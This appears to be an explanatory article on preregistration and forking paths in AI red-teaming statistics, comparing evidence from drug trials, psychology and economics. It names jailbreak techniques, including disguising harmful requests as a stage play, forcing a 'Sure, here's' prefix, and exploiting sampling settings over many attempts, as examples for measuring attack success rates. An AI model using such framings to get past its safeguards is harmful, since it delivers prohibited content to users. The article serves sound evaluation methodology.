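# Preregistration and forking paths in AI red-teaming and safety evaluation

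## What are forking paths, and what is preregistration meant to do about them?

Preregistration means recording, before collecting any data, what a study will test and how the researchers will analyse the results. The dated record sits in a registry, so readers can later compare the plan with the paper. Medical researchers have long registered their clinical trials, and psychologists took up the practice later, after many published findings failed when other teams repeated the experiments. Preregistration is meant to address the problem of forking paths, which is named after a story by Borges. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) points out that a researcher has many reasonable choices to make between a question and a result, and that the data can influence which ones she makes.

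People who test the safety of AI models make the same kind of choices, and they can revise them cheaply. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, which covers behavioural experiments with language models, Vaccaro (2026) observes that testing one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist has to recruit and pay more people.

### One small study and its alternatives

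In an invented example, a researcher has found a way to disguise harmful requests as dialogue for a stage play. She wants to know whether it works better than an older trick, which tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". She takes 200 harmful requests from a public collection and sends each one once to a single chat model, using the new disguise for a random half and the older trick for the rest. A second language model marks each answer harmful or safe. The stage play succeeds on 52 requests out of 100 and the older trick on 38. A standard significance test gives p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and she writes that her attack is more effective.

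She is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find or measure its weaknesses. Each disguise is a jailbreak, an input meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak can also work by changing the model's settings. The figures of 52% and 38% are attack success rates, the share of harmful goals for which an attack was judged to have succeeded. The second language model is the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe this as a role that a person or a simple rule that searches the answer for certain phrases could also fill.

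She did nothing improper in this study, but she could have made almost every choice differently. She could have attacked a different model, or an older version of the same one. She could have used another public collection, with more requests about fraud and fewer about weapons. A stricter judge would not have counted answers that agree to help but offer nothing usable. She sent each request once, but a real attacker can try again, so a colleague might have allowed ten tries and counted a request as broken if any worked. She could also have applied a common correction for small samples to the same test, which gives p = 0.065, and the finding would no longer be significant.

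One complete set of such choices is a specification. Four plausible models, three collections of requests, three judges and three limits on the number of tries make 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 specifications, not counting the choice of statistical test, and her paper will report one of them.

### Why one analysis is enough to mislead

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, supposing that the two attacks are in truth equally good. It therefore depends on what the researcher would have done with data she never saw, and Gelman and Loken build their argument on this. They write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and φ for all the choices about what to exclude, how to code the answers and which comparison to make. They then separate four procedures:

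- *T*(*y*): only one test is possible, and the researcher runs it.
- *T*(*y*; φ): many tests are possible, and she fixes her choices beforehand.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): she runs a single test, but other data would have led her to a different one.
- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)): she runs many tests and reports the best result. This is "fishing".

Gelman and Loken think that most researchers run only one test but choose it based on the data. When critics point this out, these researchers think they are being accused of fishing. They truthfully deny it, but wrongly treat having run only one test as proof that they fixed their choices in advance.

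The invented study shows why the denial does not help. Suppose that the requests fall into two groups of equal size, weapons and fraud, and that the two attacks are in fact equally effective. The researcher sees a wider gap between the attacks among the fraud requests, reasons that a swindler's talk suits a stage play, and tests only that group. She has run one test, and she never felt that she was choosing it. But if the wider gap had turned up among the weapons requests, she would have tested those instead, with an equally good reason. Her test therefore comes out significant whenever either group would have produced a significant result. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, about twice the nominal 5%.

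Gelman and Loken's real cases are similar. Two psychologists, Beall and Tracy, reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink, and defended the finding by saying they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accepted this, but noted that Beall and Tracy had counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another team, publishing in the same journal that year, had compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. Either rule would have seemed standard to researchers whose data fitted it. Gelman extended the point in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018) to cleaning and coding the data, which create forks just as the choice of a test does.

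Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted reasoning about what researchers would have done if the data had been different. They concede that it is odd to fault a paper on these grounds, and it may seem unfair. They have more sympathy for a researcher who admits that other data would have led her to write a different paper, and says that she is simply reporting what she found. They accept that position, but say she must then give up the claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

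They also say that multiplicity matters most where effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. A red-teamer can often reduce the noise by sending thousands more requests. But some of her choices change the quantity she is measuring, which statisticians call the estimand. Success within one try and success within ten tries are different estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing them is like comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, an error that no sample size can correct. If she chose her judge after seeing which one favoured the stage play, more data will make her estimate more precise but won't remove the effect of that selection.

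Two related practices are p-hacking and HARKing. P-hacking commonly means trying one analysis after another until a result crosses the significance threshold. Gelman and Loken came to regret the term because it suggests a conscious search, and so reassures researchers who have not conducted one. HARKing is short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", which *HARKing* (1998) defined as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. Our researcher would be doing this if she rewrote her introduction to predict that stage plays work best on fraud, and she might not notice. Hindsight bias makes outcomes look more predictable than they were, and Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, warn that researchers can sincerely believe they predicted a result they only explained afterwards.

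### How large the error can get

*Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, gives the simplest calculation. When a null hypothesis (a claim of "no difference") is true, a test at the 5% level has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. For twenty independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance that none finds anything is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and the average number of false positives is one.

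Forking paths are seldom independent, because they use the same data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) therefore simulated them in *False-Positive Psychology*. They generated random data for experiments with no real effect, normally with 20 observations per group, and tested four common kinds of researcher freedom. For each situation, they simulated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

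| Freedom in the simulation | Counterpart in the invented study | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | Use either of two judges, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | Send more requests if the first batch shows nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | Adjust for the type of request | 11.7% |
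| Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | Run three attacks and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |

Each freedom looks tolerable on its own, but a researcher who used all four would find a false effect 60.7% of the time, and 21.5% of the time even at the stricter 1% level. These rates assume that the researcher exploits every freedom and that there is no real effect, so they can't be used to estimate how much published psychology is false. However, Simmons and colleagues left out many freedoms that researchers commonly use, such as dropping participants or choosing among more than two measures.

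They also carried out the exercise on real people. In their short report, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a neutral instrumental, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Every sentence of that report was true, but the full report showed that the team had tested 34 students with three songs, looked at the results after roughly every ten participants, and collected a dozen or so measures. One of these was the father's age, which they used as a statistical control. Without that control, the p-value was 0.33.

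### Four practices for four faults

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues asked authors to disclose every measure and every condition, and to show the result without the exclusions and without the controls. They rejected the alternative of a stricter threshold for anyone who had many options, because nobody can say how many options there were, and a rule for counting them would itself be open to adjustment. By 2018, in *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn put the most weight on preregistration.

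**Preregistration** means, in the words of Nosek and colleagues, "committing to analytic steps without advance knowledge of the research outcomes". It deals with choices that depend on the data, because once φ is on file, the results cannot affect it, and readers can see whether a planned analysis is missing. The plan can be a decision tree. For example, if the judge fails to return a verdict on more than 5% of answers, a person scores them. The researcher can also depart from the plan without ruining the study. If the company withdraws the model halfway through, she reports the change and her reason for it, and readers can weigh both. Preregistration gives no protection, though, if the plan is vague or designed to game the result. Nosek and colleagues mention that someone could register a series of exclusion rules and stop at the first that gives p < 0.05, although readers could easily spot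 this. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, adds that people use "preregistration" both for registering a prediction, which exposes a theory to refutation, and for registering an analysis plan, which controls the rate of false positives. The invented study needs the analysis plan far more, since no deep theory depends on its result about stage plays.

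**A registered report** adds journal review to preregistration. Henderson and Chambers (2022) explain in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* that researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before doing the research. Reviewers assess the question and the design, and if they are satisfied, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish whatever the outcome. After the study, reviewers check whether the researchers kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow. This process is meant to counter publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published while null results are not. Ordinary preregistration doesn't prevent this, since our researcher could register her plan, find no difference between the attacks and never write the paper.

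**A locked test set** is a collection of test items that an evaluator keeps from developers and uses only under set rules. If a company tries forty versions of a safety filter against the 200 public requests and keeps the version that blocks the most, part of that version's lead will be luck with those particular requests, and that part will disappear on new requests of the same kind. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it is the forking-paths problem spread over months of engineering. A locked set guards against it, and also against contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. Machine-learning researchers have long held test data back for such reasons, but Vaccaro points out that many experiments on AI agents have nothing to hold back, because the researcher writes the prompts for the experiment and the experiment is itself the evaluation. Locking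 the test set also leaves open the choice of judge and the number of tries.

**Multiverse analysis** means running a study under every specification in a stated set of reasonable ones and reporting all the results. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three ways of measuring, two of processing the data, three statistical models and two methods of estimation, which makes 36 possible answers to one question. Researchers often display the answers as a specification curve, which plots the results in order of size and marks the choices behind each one underneath. This can expose a fragile result that preregistration alone would not reveal, because a preregistered result can be honest and still hold on only one path. If the stage play beat the older trick in 100 of the 108 specifications, the claim would look sturdy, but if it did so in only 60, the result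 would depend heavily on the choice of specification. Researchers still have to decide which specifications are reasonable, so Short and colleagues recommend preregistering the multiverse as well.

### Exploring, confirming and rerunning

These practices all allow exploratory research, which looks for claims worth testing, as well as confirmatory research, which tests a claim fixed in advance. Nosek and colleagues say that preregistration favours neither and serves to show which is which. Much red teaming is exploratory and should be. If the four-hundredth improvised prompt gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model has that weakness, regardless of how many prompts failed first or whether anyone planned the attempt. The failed prompts matter when the claim is a rate or a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teamers traditionally looked for qualitative information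 about weaknesses but now increasingly report rates and comparisons.

Gelman and Loken were lukewarm about preregistration for their own work, much of which uses public election data they already know well. They wrote that their most valuable hypotheses came from looking at the data. Where new data are easy to get, they suggested following an open-ended first experiment with a preregistered repeat. That approach suits the invented study well. The researcher could adjust her stage play freely on the first 200 requests, then write down her specification and run it once on 200 new ones.

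Vaccaro distinguishes reproducibility from credibility. A result is reproducible if the same code gives the same number, and credible if there is reason to think that nobody selected the number, knowingly or otherwise, from a larger set. Published code, which computer scientists may consider a better safeguard than preregistration, establishes only reproducibility, because it contains the path the researcher took and none of those she tried and dropped. Simmons and colleagues had made a similar objection to relying on open data in psychology. They argued that readers should not have to download a file and run their own analyses to learn that the Beatles result depended on the fathers' ages, and that a journal that lets authors leave a condition out of the paper will presumably let them leave it out of the data file.

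## Did preregistration work in medicine and psychology?

Medical researchers have routinely registered trials for about twenty years, and psychologists have registered studies in large numbers for about ten. Several teams have compared registered studies with unregistered ones, and they usually find fewer positive results among the registered. Registration may not be the cause, because nobody randomly assigned researchers to register or not. Careful teams may be both more likely to register and less likely to report spurious effects, in which case registered studies would show fewer positive results even if registration changed nothing.

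### From drug trials to psychology

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000. According to *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023), the registry was meant mainly to record every trial, including unsuccessful ones that journals might never publish, more than to hold investigators to a plan. Registration became hard to avoid in 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made it a condition of publication in its members' journals. Investigators who started recruiting patients on or after 1 July 2005 had to register before enrolling anyone, and those with older trials had until 13 September. A 2007 law, in effect since 2017, requires the sponsors of many drug trials to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post their results within a year of collecting the main data.

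A registry entry has to name the primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. The entry does not need a full analysis plan, and few include one. Investigators can edit an entry at any time, but the registry keeps the earlier versions.

Many investigators registered their trials late or not at all. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, examined 133 trials that started after the editors' deadline. Investigators had registered 52% on time and had never registered 17%. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a somewhat better record in gastroenterology, where investigators had registered 249 of 362 trials (69%) from 2017 to 2021 in advance.

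In psychology, the push for preregistration came partly from experiments on psychic powers. In 2011 Daryl Bem published a series of studies in a leading journal that appeared to show people sensing future events. Critics attributed his results to flexible analysis and selective publication. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, recall the more worrying implication that many ordinary psychology findings might be just as spurious, because Bem's methods closely resembled the field's usual ones. In 2012 some of the first preregistered psychology studies appeared on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, and in 2013 *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to accept registered reports.

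Two years later the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated a set of psychology experiments and published the results. Vaccaro reports that 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects were about half as large as the originals. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the second study can also be wrong. But the gap was far too wide to be explained by chance, and preregistration became mainstream. The Open Science Framework now holds more than 100,000 public registrations.

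### Heart trials before and after the registry

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing, but none of the earlier ones.

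Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If registration had not required investigators to declare a primary outcome in advance, they could have presented those benefits as their main results, and the success rate might not have dropped much.

Kaplan and Irvin then considered other explanations for the change. Tougher comparisons were not the reason, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Drug companies had helped to pay for or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed the results towards success. Unpublished failures could not explain the change, because nearly all trials of this size reach a journal. Better ordinary heart care, which left new treatments less to add, might explain it, as might the institute's more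 direct role in running the later trials. The sample switched from unregistered to registered trials at a single date, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say that they can't show causation.

Their list shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, some as early as 1991, so most of these teams registered a trial that was already under way. If registration made the difference, it probably did so by fixing the outcome before the analysis rather than before the trial. A low success rate is also fairly normal for very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 of the 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, so both the 57% before 2000 and the 8% after it look unusual.

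Comparing trials on the same question avoids part of the difficulty. Dechartres and colleagues used 67 meta-analyses, each pooling trials of one kind of treatment for one condition, to test whether treatments looked better in trials that were not registered in advance. A ratio below 1 would mean that they did. The combined ratio was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.02), so the difference was in the expected direction but could have been due to chance.

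A 2026 review of exercise therapy after knee replacement, *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, found a much larger gap between trials registered in advance and the rest. The average benefit was practically zero (0.06 standard deviations) in the nine trials registered in advance. The 25 trials registered late showed about as large a benefit (0.67) as the unregistered trials (0.59). But the trials registered in advance were also better run. They made up 3 of the 4 trials at low risk of bias and only 5 of the 66 at high risk, so better methods could account for much of the difference.

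Decker and Ottaviani came closest to dealing with this problem by examining how p-values were spread around 0.05 in 4,810 drug trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. If nobody selects results, their number should not jump at the point where they become significant. Primary outcomes showed such a jump when investigators had registered after the trial began, but not when they had registered before. Secondary outcomes, on which much less money depends, showed no jump in either group. The difference for primary outcomes persisted among trials by the same sponsor, so it is unlikely to be explained by honest companies registering early and dishonest ones late, although a company could still treat its more important trials differently. However, Decker and Ottaviani also cite a study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no sign that the journal editors' requirement had reduced publication bias. Registration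 probably did reduce selective reporting in drug trials, but by much less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

### Positive results in psychology

Psychologists have mostly compared how often registered and unregistered studies support their hypotheses. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found the widest gap. It compared the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

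A 96% success rate is not believable as a record of everything psychologists tried, because it would require almost every hypothesis to be true and almost every study to be large enough to show it. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports have fewer false positives and less publication bias, and both seem likely. But researchers also choose what to submit as a registered report. The format suits researchers who want to recheck a doubtful finding, because the journal will publish a failure, and doubtful findings fail more often. The comparison can't show how much of the 52-point gap comes from this choice.

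Wiseman and Watt summarise three other comparisons, and the 2026 review *Brain Association Studies in 2024* adds a fourth. The studies counted hypotheses differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Registered group | Registered, positive | Unregistered, positive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports only | 44% | 96% | Scheel and colleagues |
| Registered reports and ordinary preregistrations | 64% | 79% | Wiseman and Watt |
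| Registered reports and ordinary preregistrations | 48% | 66% | Wiseman and Watt |
| Ordinary preregistrations only | about 68% | about 68% | Wiseman and Watt |
| Brain studies that mention a preregistration | 81% | 97% | *Brain Association Studies in 2024* |

The most important comparison here, which found no difference, excluded registered reports and paired each preregistered study with an unregistered one on a related topic. The pairing may have removed gaps that other comparisons found because they compared different kinds of research. Or registered reports may have produced most of those gaps, and a plan that nobody reviews may do little. The early evidence, which Vaccaro takes as a sign that the reforms are working, supports that conclusion better for registered reports than for ordinary preregistration.

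The brain studies are inconclusive. Only 26 of the 515 were preregistered, and 5 of those 26 found nothing significant. All three replications in the sample were among the 26, which suggests that researchers who preregistered were doing somewhat different work. But sample sizes were about the same in both groups, so smaller samples do not explain why the preregistered studies found less. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) found that 10% of eligible articles were preregistered and that these supported their hypotheses less often, but by a negligible margin.

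### Switched outcomes and a retracted paper

Preregistration can't restrain researchers who can ignore their plans without consequences. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested how often this happens in five leading medical journals. They compared the reports of all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the protocols written before the trials began. For more than half of the trials, they could find no such protocol and used the registry entry instead. They did not object to declared changes, because the reporting guidelines that all five journals endorse allow them.

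Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The investigators correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. The standard was strict, since one missing secondary outcome was enough to count a trial among the 58, and the count does not show that investigators switched outcomes to get better results. But in 13 trials, at least one planned primary outcome was missing from the report altogether. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of how such switches affected significance. The switches favoured significant outcomes in half the trials.

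The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors did not accept the standard that their own journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. Anyone could use the registry to check a trial, but the journals had not done so and mostly did not welcome outsiders doing it.

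Psychologists depart from their records too. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, cite work by Franco and colleagues on survey experiments whose full questionnaires are in a shared database. About 40% of the published studies left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one outcome. In sports science, more than two-thirds of the preregistered studies contained a hypothesis missing from the registration. Researchers can legitimately add a hypothesis if they label it as exploratory, but readers who see only the word "preregistered" will assume it was planned.

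In an embarrassing failure for advocates of the reforms, a paper on the reforms' benefits was retracted. Protzko and colleagues had published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. It covered 16 new findings from four laboratories that had used preregistration, large samples and open methods, and it credited these practices with a replication rate of 86%. Other projects had reported 30% to 70%, according to the news report *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The paper's co-authors included Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, and Nelson, who also co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*. One of the researchers called the result "an existence proof" in a press release from UC Santa Barbara.

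*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, showed that the project was originally registered to test a "decline effect", the idea that studying a phenomenon could itself make the effect shrink in later studies. The data did not support this, and the researchers moved most of those results to a supplement. They then wrote the paper about replicability instead, using measures and analyses that they said they had preregistered but had not. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 and also stated in its notice that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

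Jessica (2024), one of the investigation's reviewers, describes it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The paper under investigation claimed that its pilot studies had also been preregistered, but she could find only a handful of the registrations. Two referees had pointed out the lack of detail about the pilots before publication, and the authors had not resolved it. Jessica had been fairly sympathetic to the reform movement, but afterwards she doubted that preregistration and similar practices could turn weak research into solid science.

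The retraction does not show that the practices fail. All 16 findings came from laboratories that used them, and there was no comparison group, so even an honest version of the paper could not have shown what caused the high replication rate. Because the original plan was on file with a date, Bak-Coleman and Devezer could prove that the question had changed. But registering the plan did not stop the researchers from changing the question, and nobody at the journal compared the plan with the paper in time.

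### When registration made a difference

Brodeur and colleagues tested whether the amount of detail in a registration matters. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Economists can register a trial with little more than an outline, and a detailed analysis plan is optional. Eighty-three of the articles reported trials that were registered before they ended, and 44 of these had a plan. Brodeur and colleagues compared the number of results just on either side of the significance threshold, where an excess of barely significant results suggests p-hacking or selective publication. Registration by itself made no detectable difference. Among registered trials, though, results near the threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if there was a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also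 estimated that significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as null ones with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely without one.

This evidence for detailed plans is weaker than it first appears. Brodeur and colleagues had not preregistered this part of their analysis, which rests on a few dozen articles. In a further check, trials with plans did no better than unregistered trials, which would be odd if the plans themselves were reducing p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that differences between researchers who register and those who don't may explain this result. They also warn that the benefit might disappear if journals required plans, since the economists who write them now mostly do so by choice.

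Economics registrations without analysis plans could be expected to do little. Some listed an outcome as loose as "health outcomes", which leaves an economist free to pick the measure later. About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Drug trials seem to manage with less detail. Decker and Ottaviani found no sign of p-hacking in trials registered in advance, even though few had a full plan on file. This is probably because a drug trial has fewer forks. The trials in COMPare had an average of 1.4 planned primary outcomes each, whereas the economics articles reported about 51 test results each. Naming one outcome therefore settles most of the important choices in a drug trial but very few in an economics article. A red-teaming study is more like the economics article, because researchers are free to choose the models, prompts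 and judges.

Someone also has to read the plan before the study begins. Wiseman and Watt studied a registry that Watt and Jim Kennedy had launched at Edinburgh University in 2012 for research on psychic abilities. To register a confirmatory study, researchers must state their rules for excluding data and the result they would count as evidence. The administrators ask for changes to almost every plan. Once they have accepted a plan and testing has begun, nobody can alter or withdraw it. The data supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in studies from this registry, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals.

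Psychic research is a useful test case because, if such powers do not exist, every positive result is an error. The fall from 47% to 16% is then a fall in errors rather than a sign that registered researchers picked worse hypotheses. Even 16% is more than chance alone should produce, and Wiseman and Watt note that a plan does not prevent poor randomisation or stop participants picking up cues through their ordinary senses. The comparison also has weaknesses. Watt helped to found the registry, the analysis was exploratory, and more careful researchers may have been more likely to register. Eight of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had not yet returned results, and five had stopped early. Still, the registry showed a large gap without using registered reports, while ordinary psychology registries had shown none. Wiseman and Watt think the scrutiny explains the difference.

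Journals promise to publish a registered report before the results are known, so researchers have much less reason to hunt for a positive result. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of the format from 1976 to 1992, before *Cortex* adopted it. There, 8.4% of registered reports had significant findings, compared with 28.4% of other reports. These figures and those from Scheel and colleagues make review before results the best supported of the arrangements, although no one has tested it by assigning studies at random.

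Checking preregistrations takes work. Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to compare each trial with its plan, and a second researcher and a senior academic then checked the comparison. Wiseman and Watt doubt that the large psychology registries could review every plan they receive, and suggest that researchers in particular fields set up their own small registries.

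## Which choices can change a reported attack success rate?

A red-teaming study leaves researchers many more choices than a drug trial does, and several teams have measured how much individual choices change the reported success rate. Some change it by a few percentage points, while others move the same attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

Chouldechova and colleagues offer the clearest way to sort these effects. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, the estimand, and ask researchers to define that probability before measuring it. The definition has to cover the harmful goals an attacker might have, the criterion for success, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's budget and access to the model. A study can only approximate these, with a list of requests standing in for the goals and a judge for the criterion. Two success rates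 are comparable if their estimands are worth comparing and each rate measures its estimand accurately. The definition also has to make sense, because a researcher who defined an unsafe answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" could measure that perfectly and still learn nothing about safety.

### The harmful requests

For a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of content that AI companies prohibit. When sent once without a jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B, two small open models. In some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. Either these models had almost no safeguards or many of the requests were harmless.

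Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests did not break the companies' rules on any reasonable reading. One in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline, and two clearly acceptable. The clear violation was a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-written messages, which Llama 3 refused to answer. Several of the ten asked whether the model could write campaign material, without naming a campaign. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

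The mix of topics also affects the reported rate. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 requests from two widely used collections to small open models. Llama 3.1 8B fully complied 5.9% of the time overall, but it fully complied with 45.9% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text. A researcher could defend including or excluding those requests, but excluding them would lower the overall rate considerably. A higher success rate for fraud than for weapons doesn't show that a model is weaker on fraud, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the two sets of requests, and one may be much harder than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for requests sampled from real use, where a difference between topics at least describes what happens in practice.

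### Instructions to the red team

In many exercises, people or AI agents invent attacks by following someone else's instructions instead of using a fixed list. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods and found instructions ranging from one sentence to more than five hundred words. Some did not define what counted as harmful, while others listed categories with criteria for each.

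They then tested how much the attacker's instructions matter. They took five real documents, written for exercises at Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. A single model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and they ran each attack against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable answers. One language model judged every answer.

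The team assigned the level of detail in the instructions, so this is the best-controlled result. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower type, and 17.3% when they also named a specific harm. Some effects were larger than these averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, the largest target model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, while the two narrower versions succeeded about 5% of the time, probably because explicitly mentioning something like ricin triggers a refusal.

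Other features of the instructions had larger average effects, but the evidence for them is weaker. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%). But each of the five documents either had examples or lacked them, and the rewriting preserved this, so the comparison is between a few documents that also differ in other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found the same patterns with a stronger model as attacker, but they used the same five documents, so the problem remains.

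They also estimated that the odds of success typically vary by a factor of 1.24 with the kind of harm and 1.31 with the target model. A company that rewrote its red-teaming brief between two versions of a model could therefore easily mistake the effect of the new brief for a change in the model.

### Model version and settings

The choice of model can change the success rate far more than those averages suggest. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found that one attack, at its best setting, succeeded on 81% of requests to Mistral-7B and 17% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Readers can see which model a paper tested, but they are less likely to notice the version and the settings. For example, Feffer and colleagues had to compress GLM-5.2 to run it, and they warn that compression may weaken a model's safeguards.

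The setting researchers have studied most is temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Larsen sent each of the 876 requests to four models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge sort the answers into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict. Even at temperature zero, where the answer should hardly vary, 5% to 12% of requests changed verdict between seeds, partly because the judge itself was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from all 20 answers 92.5% of the time.

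Temperature and related settings can have little effect on a reported attack success rate, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B Chat under 49 combinations of these settings and recorded how often a single attempt succeeded. The rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But when they counted a request as a success if any of 49 attempts worked, the rate climbed steeply with temperature. The settings mattered mainly in combination with the number of attempts.

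### Number of attempts

Suppose that one attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the probability of at least one success in *K* = 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore have a reported success rate close to 100% when a single success is enough to count.

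In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's settings, and compared it with GCG, an established attack, on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. For each request, though, their method drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of these 392 answers for the judge. GCG got one answer per request. The first figure in effect estimates the probability that at least one of 392 answers succeeds, and the second estimates the probability that a single answer does. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these two figures therefore cannot show which attack is better. GCG produces 500 candidate attacks while it searches, so a fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 of those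 candidates succeeded.

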